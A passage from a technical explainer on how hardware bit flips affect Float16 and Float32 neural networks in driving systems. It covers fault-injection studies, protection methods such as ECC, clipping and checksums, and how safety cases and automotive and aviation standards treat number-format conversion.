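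A cross-version test shows whether a result from one release holds on another, and a cross-precision test does the same for number formats. The experiment on 0.10.3 was a cross-version test of the search method, though the number format also happened to change. Zhao and colleagues concluded that their method works across versions. If the data are sound, that conclusion is fair, because the method only had to find harmful bits in the new system, not explain why they were harmful.

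### Harmful bits exist, but how often will a fault hit one?

A single repeatable drive can prove that a system contains harmful bits if the car crashes with those bits flipped and drives safely without the flips. Sample size and the choice of baseline hardly matter for this. To prove it for openpilot 0.10.3, the team would need to confirm that its software flipped exactly the intended bits, which is one of the issues that led it to withdraw the paper. It is still plausible that 0.10.3 contains harmful bits, since the GPUHammer attack ruined image classifiers by flipping a single bit in a Float16 weight.

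A search for the worst bits does not measure how often random faults cause harm. STAFI's 35% is the chance of a forward hazard once particular bits have flipped. To estimate the risk in service, a safety engineer also needs the chance that a natural fault would flip those bits or others that are equally harmful. The old network has about 17 quadrillion (1.7 × 10^16) pairs of bits, so two random flips would almost never hit one particular pair. But a huge number of other pairs might do the same damage, and a search that stops at the worst pair does not count them.

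In the robot study, the networks that failed after a few chosen bit flips tolerated random faults, so results for chosen and random flips can differ widely. The result for chosen flips is relevant to an attacker who can pick which bits to flip, but it is nearly irrelevant to cosmic rays without a count of harmful bits.

The team did not test random sites on 0.10.3. Its only alternative method used the top 50 weights and produced one lane hazard in 40 drives. If this method again flipped only sign bits, as it did on the old release, the result provides almost no evidence about random flips in exponent bits. The experiment also cannot show whether the same bits matter in both systems, because the redesigned network's weights do not correspond one-to-one with the old ones.

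### Designing the missing test

The missing experiment requires running each release's network in both formats, which would fill all four columns of the table of invented numbers above. For the new release, a team can expand the Float16 weights to Float32 without changing their values, because Float32 can represent every Float16 number exactly. If both versions then do their arithmetic in Float32, their fault-free outputs will be identical, and any difference under faults must come from how the weights are stored. For the old release, the team has to round the Float32 weights to Float16 and, before injecting faults, check how many decisions change, as described earlier. After measuring the effect of storage, the team can repeat the test with native Float16 arithmetic on the device that goes into the car.

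The fault sites can match as well. The team can flip the corresponding bit of the same weight in both versions and run the same drive with the same random seed. The 16 extra bits of a Float32 weight need their own sample. If every stored bit is equally likely to flip, the difference in risk for each weight is proportional to

Σ over the 16 matched bits of (h₃₂ − h₁₆) + Σ over the 16 extra bits of h₃₂

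where h₃₂ and h₁₆ are the chances that flipping a given bit causes a hazard in Float32 and in Float16. A positive total means that Float32 storage is riskier over the same operating hours. The second sum can never be negative, so Float16 can be the riskier format only if its matched bits do more harm than their counterparts.

The team should test random faults first, because only they can give a failure rate. It can still concentrate on top exponent bits if it reweights the results as described earlier. Targeted faults need a separate search for each of the four networks, with the same computing time and the same kinds of bits allowed. The team can then easily test the bits found in the Float32 version on the Float16 version, and the reverse, to see whether the same bits matter in both formats. Across releases, it can only compare broader patterns, such as which types of layer are most fragile.

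Most of the computing time should go to testing new fault sites instead of repeating tests. Suppose the team tests 1,000 matched sites once in each format, and 60 cause a hazard only in Float32 while 30 do so only in Float16. The hazard rate is then 3 percentage points higher in Float32, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points. Sites with the same outcome in both formats do not affect this difference. If the formats were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Randomness in the simulator can also make a matched pair differ, so the team should run some pairs several times and include many fault-free drives for all four networks.

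Testing 1,000 sites in each of four networks is practical. It takes 4,000 one-minute drives, or 67 hours per scenario if the simulator runs in real time. Nine scenarios would take 25 days on one computer, or less if several computers shared the work.

In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025) tested two lane-keeping functions in nine driving scenarios, combining a straight road, a winding road and a road with an obstacle with daylight, night and rain. Road and traffic conditions strongly affected how much harm a fault did. Their method first identifies the most vulnerable parts of the network without driving, then runs closed-loop tests only on those parts, which cut the computing effort by a factor of up to 43 over testing everything. The method suits the targeted half of the experiment, but a rate for random faults has to include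 the robust parts too.

Hegde and colleagues also warn that simulation tools such as CARLA and openpilot's often oversimplify vehicle motion. Their own study used a commercial automotive simulator, and its results closely matched tests with real hardware in the loop. A team using CARLA should repeat at least some of its drives with a more realistic vehicle model, especially those in which the car narrowly avoided a collision.

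Faults can also occur outside the weights. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a hardware-in-the-loop platform that flips bits in processor and GPU registers while an automated driving system runs, so each error spreads through later calculations. Adding such faults would show whether a format that better tolerates faults in memory also better tolerates faults in the processor. The earlier beam tests suggest that it might not.

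The team should also decide in advance how it will report small differences. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts openpilot's driving network to a new simulator, is a good example to follow, although it does not study hardware faults. In its main comparisons, it changes one setting at a time, runs both versions with the same random seeds and calls any difference too small for the test to detect "not resolved". For instance, the last of its five rounds of closed-loop training lowered the driving score by 0.006, which the paper does not present as a loss.

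If Float16 were safer in both releases, a team would have some reason to expect the same in the next one. If it were safer in one and less safe in the other, the effect of the format would depend on the network, and every new release would need its own test. comma.ai has already replaced the version that Zhao and colleagues tested. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the driving model in that release learned to drive entirely in a simulator that is itself a neural network. The company has since launched a hardware upgrade that runs a much larger driving model on a desktop GPU.

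## Protecting 16-bit weights against faults

A test like the one just described would measure a number format's risk, which an engineer can then reduce by adding protection. Most defences work in both formats, but several are harder to use in Float16 because it has fewer spare fraction bits, a lower overflow limit and larger rounding errors.

### Memory ECC

The usual code adds 8 check bits to each 64-bit word so that it can repair one flipped bit. Sharing one repair among four Float16 weights instead of two Float32 weights might seem to make ECC weaker for Float16, but at an equal bit error rate it makes no difference to the most dangerous bits. A top exponent bit stays wrong only if it flips and at least one of the other 71 bits in its word flips too. If each bit flips with a small probability p, the chance of this is about

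71p²

in either format.

In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in two small vision transformers, each with about 5.7 million weights. ECC kept accuracy high up to a bit error rate of 10^−5. The formula helps explain this limit. It predicts an average of 0.04 wrong top exponent bits per network at 10^−5, but four at 10^−4, enough to damage almost every run.

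Natural radiation alone would take about 1,100 years to produce a bit error rate of 10^−5, assuming the 1,000 FIT per million bits used earlier. Error rates that high are more relevant to failing memory or memory running at a low voltage. Mubarik and colleagues calculate that, at the natural rate, ECC cuts uncorrected errors in 8 megabytes of on-chip memory from 64,000 FIT to about 0.004 FIT.

One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells. In a simulation by Mubarik and colleagues, ECC corrected only 52% of upsets that hit two adjacent cells in a conventional memory layout, but all of them when the layout put adjacent cells in different words. A buyer should therefore ask about the memory's layout as well as whether it has ECC.

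ECC detects a double-bit error but cannot correct it, so the car needs a way to reload the weights from a clean copy and restart in time. ECC also misses many faults in the processor core, as the beam tests showed.

Using 128-bit words cuts the extra storage from 12.5% to 7%, but it makes two flips in the same word more likely. *SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many GPUs have no ECC and presents a software alternative. As part of this system, the GPU sends each layer's weights back to the CPU, which compares them with a clean copy while the GPU works on the next layer. If they differ, the software restarts from the faulty layer. The full system kept its accuracy with about 4,000 flipped bits and added less than 9% to the running time. It assumes that the CPU's copy and the GPU's registers and caches are free of faults. Float16 weights would halve the data to send back,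 and the comparison doesn't need to allow for rounding because it checks for identical bits.

### Activation clipping

Clipping limits the damage from a corrupted weight. Before deployment, developers run the network without faults and record the smallest and largest activations in each layer. In service, the software replaces any activation outside that range with the nearest bound. For example, if a layer's upper bound is 12 and a bit flip in a weight produces an activation of 1,638 in Float16 or 8.5 × 10^36 in Float32, clipping reduces it to 12.

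Schmedding and colleagues tested clipping on Learning by Cheating, the fully autonomous research system described earlier. They drove with four corrupted Float32 versions of its network, which has 40 convolutional layers:

| Layer with the fault | Accidents without clipping | Accidents with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% |
| 37 | 100% | 100% |
| 38 | 84.7% | 78.4% |

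Later layers can tolerate the value left after an error in an early layer is clipped. Near the output, a clipped value affects the planned path almost directly, and a value clipped to 12 is still badly wrong if the correct value was 1. A safety case that relies on clipping, such as the one in the next section, therefore needs another defence for the last layers, for example a spare copy of their weights.

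Each row describes one corrupted network, so the table does not show how often clipping works. In a broader test, Schmedding and colleagues put faults in the 500 most important weights and tested driving on three types of road in several kinds of weather. Clipping helped in every case, and the improvement was large in cloudy weather, the condition they had used to measure the bounds. A team should measure bounds in all the conditions the car will meet, because bounds that are too narrow can also distort correct activations.

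Clipping bounds from the Float32 network may not suit the Float16 version. For example, the vision transformer DINOv2-L had Float32 activations of up to 356,409, a bound that would become infinity in Float16 and clip nothing. The software must also replace NaNs explicitly, because a range check can miss them. Adding clipping may change how the compiler builds the network, so the team should compare the clipped version with the Float32 reference again.

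### Check bits inside the weights

If the lowest fraction bits of a weight hardly matter, they can hold check bits without using extra memory. Ahmadilivani and colleagues propose the MSET scheme, which overwrites the last two fraction bits with copies of the top exponent bit. Before inference, the software takes the majority value of the three bits.

In Float16, the weight 0.05 has the exponent field 01010 and the fraction field 1001100110. MSET copies the top exponent bit, 0, into the last two fraction bits, which lowers the stored value from 0.04999 to 0.04993. If a fault then changes the top exponent bit to 1, the software takes a majority vote of the three bits and restores the 0.

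Overwriting a weight's two lowest bits changes its value by at most 0.00004% in Float32, 0.3% in Float16 and 2.3% in bfloat16. The Float16 maximum is about six times the largest error from rounding a weight to Float16. Ahmadilivani and colleagues saw no measurable effect on the accuracy of their Float32 and Float16 networks, but a team should still count how many decisions change.

MSET fails only if at least two of the three copies flip, which has a probability of about 3p². The formulas for ECC and MSET give these averages for the networks in the study, in either format:

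| Bit error rate | Wrong top exponent bits, no protection | With ECC | With MSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−5 | 57 | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| 3 × 10^−5 | 170 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 10^−4 | 568 | 4 | 0.2 |

This fits the finding that MSET kept networks working at a bit error rate of 3 × 10^−5, beyond the limit of ECC. At 10^−4, the networks needed both MSET and ECC. A Float32 network has about 18,000 flipped bits at that rate, so damage to the bits that MSET leaves unprotected probably adds up. Without protection, Float16 did slightly better than Float32.

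The copies help only when the software checks them. If it votes only while loading the network, a weight that flips an hour later will stay wrong until the network is reloaded.

Float32 also has spare bits in its exponent. Most weights have an exponent field that starts with 0111, and Ahmadilivani and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that forces the first three of these bits to 011. This scheme does not work for Float16, which lacks the extra exponent bits.

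### The bit layout of UniCASE

UniCASE, the format from Hassan and Rehman, protects more of each weight but gives up more precision. Its 16 bits store 0.05 like this:

| Field | Number of bits | Bits for 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 |
| Range indicator (1 for weights of 2 or more) | 1 | 0 |
| Exponent | 4 | 1010 |
| Fraction | 5 | 10011 |
| Parity | 5 | 10011 |

Together, the indicator and the four exponent bits match Float16's exponent field, 01010. For ordinary weights, UniCASE is therefore Float16 with half its fraction bits replaced by check bits. The five remaining fraction bits give 0.0498, and the decoder fills in the missing bits with a fixed pattern.

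Each protected bit has its own five-bit code. The hardware combines codes with bitwise XOR, which gives a 1 in each position where an odd number of the codes have a 1. The encoder sets the parity bits so that the codes of all the protected bits that are 1 combine to 00000.

For the weight 0.05, two exponent bits and the first fraction bit are set. Their codes, 00101, 10111 and 11010, combine to 01000. The encoder sets the first, fourth and fifth parity bits, whose codes, 01110, 11111 and 11001, also combine to 01000, so all six codes together give 00000. If a fault then sets the indicator, which would turn the weight into about 3,264, the result changes to 00111. This is the indicator's code, so the decoder flips that bit back.

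Five parity bits allow 32 different results, but correcting every single flip and every run of two or three adjacent flips would take 46. Hassan and Rehman therefore give full protection only to the sign, the indicator, the upper two exponent bits and the parity bits. They correct only single flips in four less sensitive bits and leave the last three fraction bits uncorrected.

The decoder can miscorrect two non-adjacent flips. For example, the codes of the sign bit and the second exponent bit, 10011 and 01010, XOR to 11001, which is also the code of the last parity bit. If both bits flip, the decoder changes the parity bit instead and leaves both errors in the weight without warning. Ordinary ECC would detect this pair of flips.

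UniCASE reduces accuracy only slightly when there are no faults. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, ResNet18 scored 80.3% in both Float32 and UniCASE, while MobileNetV2 fell from 79.6% to 79.2%. Under faults, UniCASE did better than two earlier formats with built-in check bits. But Hassan and Rehman compared it with unprotected Float32, not unprotected Float16, so their results do not show how much a Float16 network would gain from it.

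### Scaling the weights before storage

Fuengfusin and Tamukoh multiply each layer's weights by a constant before storing them, so that the largest is just below 2. After reading a weight, the software divides it by the same constant.

If the largest weight in a layer is 0.5, the scaling constant is about 4. Without scaling, flipping the exponent bit with a place value of 4 turns a weight of 0.05 into 0.8, which is larger than any normal weight in the layer. With scaling, the same weight is stored as 0.2. If the top exponent bit does not flip, the worst single flip raises the stored value to 0.8, which becomes 0.2 after dividing by 4. No flip of the other bits can raise a stored value to 2 or more, so the restored weight cannot be much larger than the largest original weight.

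The method does not protect the top exponent bit, and it was tested on the assumption that this bit never flips. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh suggest protecting the bit with ECC, or keeping it at zero by limiting all weights to less than 2 in magnitude. Only two weights in their four networks had magnitudes of 2 or more. Limiting them lowered AlexNet's accuracy to 56.50%, but the paper gives the original accuracy as 57.55% in one place and 56.55% in another.

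At a bit error rate of 10^−3 in all the other bits, the networks had these average accuracies on ImageNet:

| Network | No faults | Float32, largest weight scaled to 1 | Float32, just below 2 | Float16, largest weight scaled to 1 | Float16, just below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 2.7% | 34.3% | 2.8% | 32.4% |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 14.8% | 53.3% | 23.5% | 56.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 4.8% | 53.8% | 4.4% | 59.9% |
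| DenseNet169 | 75.6% | 7.0% | 56.7% | 3.9% | 58.6% |

Better scaling gains an average of 42 percentage points in Float32 and 43 in Float16. With it, Float16 did slightly better than Float32 in three of the four networks, but this could be due to chance, because each figure comes from only ten trials, whose results varied by 3 to 9 points. The table has no results for unscaled weights. Results would probably be worse for them in layers whose largest weight is well below 1, because a bit flip could then produce a weight many times larger than normal.

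Even with the best scaling, the networks lost at least 13 points at this very high error rate. The method also requires a division for every weight. To avoid that, the software can leave the weights scaled and divide only the final outputs, but this lowered AlexNet's fault-free accuracy in Float32 from 56.55% to 54.13%. In Float16 it could also cause overflow, because scaling eight layers by 4 each would multiply the outputs by 65,536, which is more than the largest Float16 value.

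### Protecting only the bits that matter

ECC protects the last fraction bit as strongly as the top exponent bit. Mubarik and colleagues designed a memory that varies the protection by bit position. It corrects single flips and detects double flips in the sign and exponent, only corrects single flips in the upper fraction bits, and leaves the lowest fraction bits unprotected. The design covers activations and running totals, while weights keep full ECC, so it can complement weight protection but not replace it.

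All 16 networks tested tolerated faults in six of the fraction bits in Float16 and 15 in Float32. Leaving those bits unprotected cuts the number of bits to protect by 37.5% in Float16 and 47% in Float32. The number of safe bits falls by up to one for each extra adjacent bit that flips in the same event, so only four Float16 bits are safe when three adjacent bits flip together.

The encoding and decoding circuits take up 27.8% less area than those for ordinary ECC. Running the less important part of the memory at a lower voltage reduces the energy of each read by about 14% in Float16 and Float32, not counting a small overhead for connecting the two voltages. However, the predicted rate of uncorrected errors in 8 megabytes rises from about 0.005 to 127 FIT in the bfloat16 version, although Mubarik and colleagues expect these errors to occur in fraction bits.

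The code can also mistake two flips in sign or exponent bits for one flip in an upper fraction bit. The decoder would then change a correct bit and leave the two flipped bits wrong. One more check bit prevents this, and a safety-critical product should include it.

The full-system tests used bfloat16, so their results are indirect evidence for Float16. In those tests, the language model Llama-3 8B kept its perplexity of 5.37, and image classifiers kept their accuracy, with bit error rates of 10^−3 in the unprotected bits and 10^−7 in the protected bits.

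### A lower-precision copy as a checker

A program can catch the arithmetic errors that ECC misses by repeating the calculation and comparing the results. *Reduced Precision DWC* (dos Santos, Brandalero and colleagues, 2020) cuts the overhead by running the second copy in lower precision. The software raises an alarm if the two results differ by more than rounding can explain. It can then repeat the calculation with both copies in full precision, to rule out a false alarm.

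They used a 32-bit copy to check 64-bit programs on NVIDIA GPUs. In a neutron beam, the copy detected 74% of errors on average and 86% in the best case. When they injected single bit flips into a large matrix multiplication, the method compared with full duplication as follows:

| Method | Extra time | Extra energy | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit copy | 13% | 62% | 63% |
| Full 64-bit copy | 70% | 108% | over 95% |

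In matrix multiplication and the other complete programs, about 90% of the missed errors changed the output by less than 1%. None of 1,000 injected faults that changed values in YOLOv3's matrices by 1% made the detector miss an object or report one that wasn't there. Larger errors, between 1% and 100%, did so in about 12% of cases.

A Float16 copy checking a Float32 network would be less sensitive, because Float16's larger rounding errors require a much higher alarm threshold. Over 1,024 operations entirely in Float16, the total rounding error will probably stay below about 5% if individual errors are independent and average zero, but the worst case is many times larger. Even a 5% threshold could miss some errors that YOLOv3 could not tolerate. Keeping the copy's running totals in Float32 would reduce the rounding error. The copy could also overflow on values within Float32's range, which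 would cause false alarms.

The speed advantage may shrink as well. On the GPUs in the study, 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic have separate circuits, so the copy ran on cores that would otherwise have been idle. Ordinary Float16 instructions run on the same cores as Float32, so a Float16 copy would have to share those cores with the original. If the product already runs in Float16, the copy would have to use an even smaller format, such as 8-bit integers, or the team would have to run a second full Float16 copy.

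A second calculation can't reveal a wrong weight if both calculations read that weight from the same place. Storing separate Float16 weights for the second calculation would solve this, but it would add 50% to the memory a Float32 network needs.

### Checksums on matrix products

A checksum is a cheaper way to check a matrix multiplication. If C = AB, the sum of each row of C must equal the result of multiplying A by the row sums of B. For example:

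A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], C = [19 22; 43 50]

The rows of B add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying A by these sums gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93, which match the row sums of C. If a fault turns the 22 into 352, the first row of C adds up to 371 instead of 41. For large matrices, this check takes far fewer operations than multiplying A by B again.

Rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on healthy hardware, so the software needs a threshold. The classical choice is

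threshold = K × u, valid only if K × u ≤ 0.01

Here K is the number of products in each sum, and u is the gap between 1 and the next number in the format. For K = 4,096, the threshold is 0.0005 in Float32, 4 in Float16 and 32 in bfloat16, so only the Float32 value is valid. The longest sum that meets the condition has about 84,000 products in Float32, 10 in Float16 and one in bfloat16.

In *Calibrating the Checksum*, Khosla (2026) set the threshold by measurement. Khosla ran 20,000 fault-free bfloat16 multiplications on one GPU, recorded the checksum differences, and estimated a threshold that would cause one false alarm per million multiplications. With this threshold, the check caught 156 of 200 single flips in sign bits (78%) and 304 of 400 in exponent bits (76%), which missed the 90% target Khosla had set in advance for exponent bits. It caught none of 600 faults in the three lowest fraction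 bits, but networks can usually tolerate those.

A car may also need a stricter threshold. A network that does 100 matrix multiplications per run and runs 20 times a second does a million of them in just over eight minutes. One false alarm in that time is acceptable if the car responds by repeating a single matrix multiplication, but not if it hands control back to the driver.

Khosla did not test detection in Float16. Float16 has smaller rounding errors than bfloat16, so a lower threshold might be possible, but a team would have to measure it on the chip used in the product. *V-ABFT* (2026) describes a method that instead calculates the threshold from the variance of the data. On Huawei's Ascend AI chips, the method adds about 12% to the running time on average.

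The check must also treat infinities and NaNs as alarms. Khosla's first analysis missed these values and so understated detection by up to 14 percentage points in some tests.

Real faults may be harder to detect than injected ones. Khosla cites a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which Float32 checksums detected no errors on 14 of 15 production machines known to be faulty.

A checksum, like a second calculation, can miss a wrong weight. If a bit in the weight flips before the software adds up the rows of B, both sides of the comparison contain the same error and still agree. Calculating the row sums before deployment and storing them in protected memory avoids this, because a later flip changes only one side. The stored sums must come from the final Float16 weights, since sums from the original Float32 weights would differ slightly even without a fault.

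## Building a safety argument for a Float16 network

After a team has compared the Float16 and Float32 versions of its network, measured fault rates and added protection, it still has to show that the results together justify putting the network in a car. Engineers do this in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. It breaks a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians reliably enough", into smaller claims that evidence can support directly. It also lists the conditions under which the evidence holds.

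Changing the number format can violate those conditions without anyone noticing. The test reports on file may all still be accurate, but they describe a different program from the one now running in the car.

### Four claims to check again

The most basic claim is that the converted Float16 network behaves like the validated Float32 one. The labelled test data, the list of dangerous situations and the pass marks can be reused because they don't depend on the arithmetic. The Float32 results serve only as a reference, which the team has to compare with results from the final Float16 build, made by the product's compiler and running on the product's processor.

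Shin's study shows that a network's accuracy can depend on the processor. When Shin ran an 8-bit network with its own scaling factors on a Qualcomm processor, the processor did not apply those factors and accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. The network still compiled and ran without an error message. But two boards with different chips and software versions agreed on all 1,000 test images, because both used the same integer routines. Evidence from one processor might therefore apply to another that runs identical routines. This assumption is safer for integers than for Float16, because integer sums, unlike Float16 sums, are exact in any order.

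If the safety case relies on a robustness proof for the Float32 network, the team has to prove the same property again for the Float16 network. This takes a new proof for the rounded weights, an allowance for Float16 arithmetic and a check for overflow. Murray's tool certified nothing in Float16, even for fairly small networks, so a team may have to withdraw its claim of proven robustness and rely on tests.

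The claim that hardware faults rarely cause hazards depends on how often faults occur and how often they do harm. The fault rate per bit carries over from Float32 to Float16 if the memory and its voltage stay the same. The driving scenarios and the definition of a hazard also carry over, but the proportion of faults that do harm does not. The processor core's error rate doesn't carry over either, because Float16 arithmetic can use different circuits. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that each network needs its own analysis and that even updating the weights could change the result. Conversion to Float16 is such an update because it rounds the weights. The openpilot tests showed that results from another release can't replace this analysis.

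Ruospo and colleagues also studied permanent faults, in which a defective circuit holds a bit at 0 or 1. In a small digit classifier, these faults did more harm in the convolutional layers than in the later ones, the opposite of what earlier work had found for temporary bit flips. A safety case therefore needs separate figures for permanent and temporary faults. The team injected faults only in software and acknowledges that such fault models are not very accurate, so some of the evidence should come from the actual chip.

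The last claim in the safety case is that the protection works as well as it did in tests. ECC's guarantee is the same for any number format, so it carries over to Float16. Because clipping bounds, checksum thresholds and check bits inside the weights depend on the format, the team has to set them again for Float16 and measure how many harmful faults they catch.

### A published safety case that excludes Float16

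*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) presents a prototype safety case for image classifiers that use a range check, similar to the clipping described earlier. Its top goal is that the system is sufficiently safe despite soft errors. The paper supports this goal by arguing that the system detects critical errors, limits their effect and does not make the remaining ones more severe.

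Seven context statements define where the argument applies. One requires a number format with eight exponent bits and names Float32 and bfloat16. Float16 has five, so the argument does not cover it.

The team expresses risk as:

loss probability = fault probability × [(1 − detection) + (1 − mitigation)]

risk = sum over all fault types of (loss probability × severity)

Suppose a fault occurs once in a million hours, and the system detects 99% of the resulting errors and mitigates 98%. The loss probability is then 0.000001 × (0.01 + 0.02), or three losses in 100 million hours. The formula works only when both percentages are high, since with no detection and no mitigation it gives two losses per fault.

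To measure detection, Geissler and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in Float32 networks and tested them on ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Location of the flip | Correct answers that became wrong | Share of these that the range check caught | Share of these due to the top exponent bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 1.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 2.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
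| AlexNet | Weight | 2.2% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Activation | 1.3% | 100% | 96% |
| VGG-16 | Activation | 1.6% | 100% | 40% |
| AlexNet | Activation | 1.3% | 99.4% | 25% |

A separate test flipped only the sign and exponent bits of weights. Setting out-of-range activations to zero reduced the resulting wrong answers by a factor of more than 50. Setting them to the nearest bound was much less effective in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

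Detection works this well partly because Float32 has a wide exponent range. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight of 0.001 turns it into about 3.4 × 10^35 in Float32. With an input of 1, the range check would catch this error unless the sum turned negative and ReLU removed it. In Float16, the same flip gives about 66. The upper bounds in VGG-16 ranged from 20 to 360 depending on the layer, so in some layers the check would accept an activation of 66 as normal. The network might tolerate an error of that size, but the Float32 results don't show whether it would.

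One of the team's repair methods, Backflip, depends on the number format. It uses the size of a wrong value to work out which bit probably flipped. In Float32, flipping any exponent bit below the top one multiplies a number by at most 2^64. Backflip therefore attributes anything more than 2^64 times the upper bound to the top bit and resets it to zero. No finite Float16 number is that large, so the rule would never apply. The equivalent factor for Float16 is 2^8, or 256. With a bound of 360, the threshold would be 92,160, which is also beyond the Float16 limit.

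A Float16 version of this safety case therefore needs new detection and mitigation rates, not just the removal of the condition about exponent bits. Even the extension to bfloat16 is an inference, because every experiment used Float32. Geissler and colleagues base it on their finding that flipped fraction bits did no harm. That is a reasonable argument about faults, but it does not show that a bfloat16 network makes the same decisions as the Float32 one when there are no faults.

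The team treats infinities and NaNs as a negligible risk because the system can rerun the network or switch to a fallback. In any format, however, if the cause is a flipped bit in a weight, rerunning the network does not help unless the software reloads that weight first.

The severity rule may not suit every product either. For a traffic-camera network, Geissler and colleagues counted an error as critical only if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as labelling a pedestrian as a car or as background. They treated the reverse as harmless because it would usually make a vehicle more cautious. In an emergency-braking system, however, a falsely detected pedestrian could cause a sudden stop in fast traffic.

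### Counting damaged images

Some of the same researchers went on to study object detectors. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, again used only Float32 and limited their conclusions to formats with the same number of exponent bits. Their main contribution is a measure called IVMOD, which counts the images that a fault has silently corrupted:

IVMOD = images in which the number of missed or invented objects changed / all images tested

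Images with an infinity or NaN go into a separate rate.

Average precision, the usual score for detectors, pools the objects from all images and ranks them by confidence, which can exaggerate the effect of faults. On a set of road scenes, single bit flips in the weights of YOLOv3 cut its average precision from 89.4% to 34.4%. Yet in the example examined, only 3.2% of 1,000 images had corrupted results. Those images contained so many confident false detections that they dominated the score.

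Average precision can also hide damage from faults. In a safety case based on this metric, Faster R-CNN would have appeared almost immune to weight faults, because its average precision changed by less than one percentage point. But the faults silently corrupted its output for 1.5% to 1.8% of the images, and those images lost on average about 10% of their correct detections on one dataset and 30% on another.

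Across all the detectors, IVMOD was 0.4% to 1.8% for flips in activations and 1.5% to 4.2% for flips in weights. IVMOD does not measure severity, so Qutub and colleagues reported that separately, for instance as the share of the image covered by falsely detected objects. For YOLOv3 on the road scenes, that share averaged 81% after a harmful weight fault.

They also tested whether errors last long enough to matter, by looking for false objects that appeared in at least 10 of 15 consecutive frames, or half a second of video. A permanent fault in a random weight bit had a 3% chance of producing such an object.

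IVMOD compares only totals, so it can miss damage. If a fault hides one pedestrian and reveals another that the network had missed, the number of missed objects stays the same and IVMOD counts the image as undamaged. A safety team should match objects one by one instead. The team could then also use the measure to compare the Float32 and Float16 networks running without faults, which would put conversion errors and hardware errors in the same unit.

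### What the car standards require

ISO 26262 (2018), the main standard for electrical and electronic failures in cars, grades hazards from ASIL A to ASIL D, the highest risk class. For ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once per 100 million hours (10^−8 per hour, or 10 FIT). This target covers all the hardware behind the function, including sensors and brake electronics, so the processor that runs the network can account for only part of it. The loss rate in the example above, three in 100 million hours, would be three times the target for the whole function.

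Under another ASIL D target, single faults that the safety mechanisms miss and that can directly violate the safety goal should make up no more than 1% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware. A range check that catches fewer harmful faults in Float16 could therefore push this share above 1%, even if the total failure rate is acceptable.

The 10 FIT target is hard to meet, since the vision transformers in the earlier beam tests had error rates slightly above it on low-confidence images. A wrong output on a single frame might not violate a safety goal, but the team has to show that it doesn't.

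The safety targets are the same for Float16 and Float32, and only the evidence for meeting them changes. ISO 26262 has no specific rules for the number format of a neural network, but it requires an impact analysis for every change. If the team tests the software on different hardware from the product's, it must also analyse the differences between the two, and the standard gives different bit widths as an example.

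ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance for AI in road vehicles. Its scope includes unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it covers both conversion errors and bit flips. The scope does not mention number formats.

### What aviation guidance says about conversion

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, addresses conversion more directly in the second issue of its Concept Paper on machine learning, from March 2024. It asks applicants to set limits on how far the deployed network's outputs may differ from the trained network's. Applicants then have to identify every conversion step, along with the software and hardware it needs, and confirm that the network's behaviour stays within those limits. If an optimisation affects behaviour, they have to assess it as part of the training process.

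The paper lists "choice of the arithmetic" among the allowable optimisations and gives fixed-point numbers as an example. The objectives on conversion do not mention Float16.

Applicants also have to test the deployed network's performance, stability and robustness, and then test it on the target hardware with its sensors. They must analyse the differences between the training computer and the computer used to verify the deployed network, unless they verify all of the network's properties on the target hardware. EASA says specific guidance for GPUs still has to be developed, partly because a GPU's internal scheduling can vary from run to run.

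The Concept Paper is guidance, not law. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue on June 3, 2026, and invited comments until August 12. In November 2025, the agency proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU AI Act.

A joint European and US industry group is drafting a standard, ED-324, that covers the same step. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) describes the standard's aim as exact reproduction of the trained network on the aircraft's hardware, which a Float16 copy of a Float32 network can't literally achieve.

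Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a more practical interpretation, in which the deployed network has to meet the same pass marks as the original. They distinguish four levels of replication, each stricter than the one before:

- the same mathematical functions
- the same number format
- the same order of operations
- the same execution on the hardware, with identical outputs

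A conversion from Float32 to Float16 preserves only the first of these. The original network then needs some reserve to absorb the differences. For a network that outputs a number, the rule is:

largest error after conversion ≤ largest original error + largest difference between the two networks

Suppose a network must estimate an obstacle's distance to within 2 metres, and its largest Float32 error on the test set is 1.7 metres. If converting the network to Float16 changes no estimate by more than 0.3 metres, it still passes on that test set.

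For a classifier, the cautious assumption is that conversion to Float16 reverses every correct answer whose lead over the runner-up is small enough for rounding error to erase. A network that is 97% accurate in Float32, with 1.5% of all cases correct by such a small lead, will stay at least 95.5% accurate, which meets a 95% requirement. Valot and colleagues found that converted networks could keep their required properties. But a network can meet its accuracy target and still make new mistakes, so the team should set a separate limit on dangerous changes.

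As of September 2025, both EASA's guidance and the draft of ED-324 covered only systems whose failure would have consequences classed as minor or major, the least critical categories, so neither applied to a network whose failure could destroy an aircraft.

### Changes after approval

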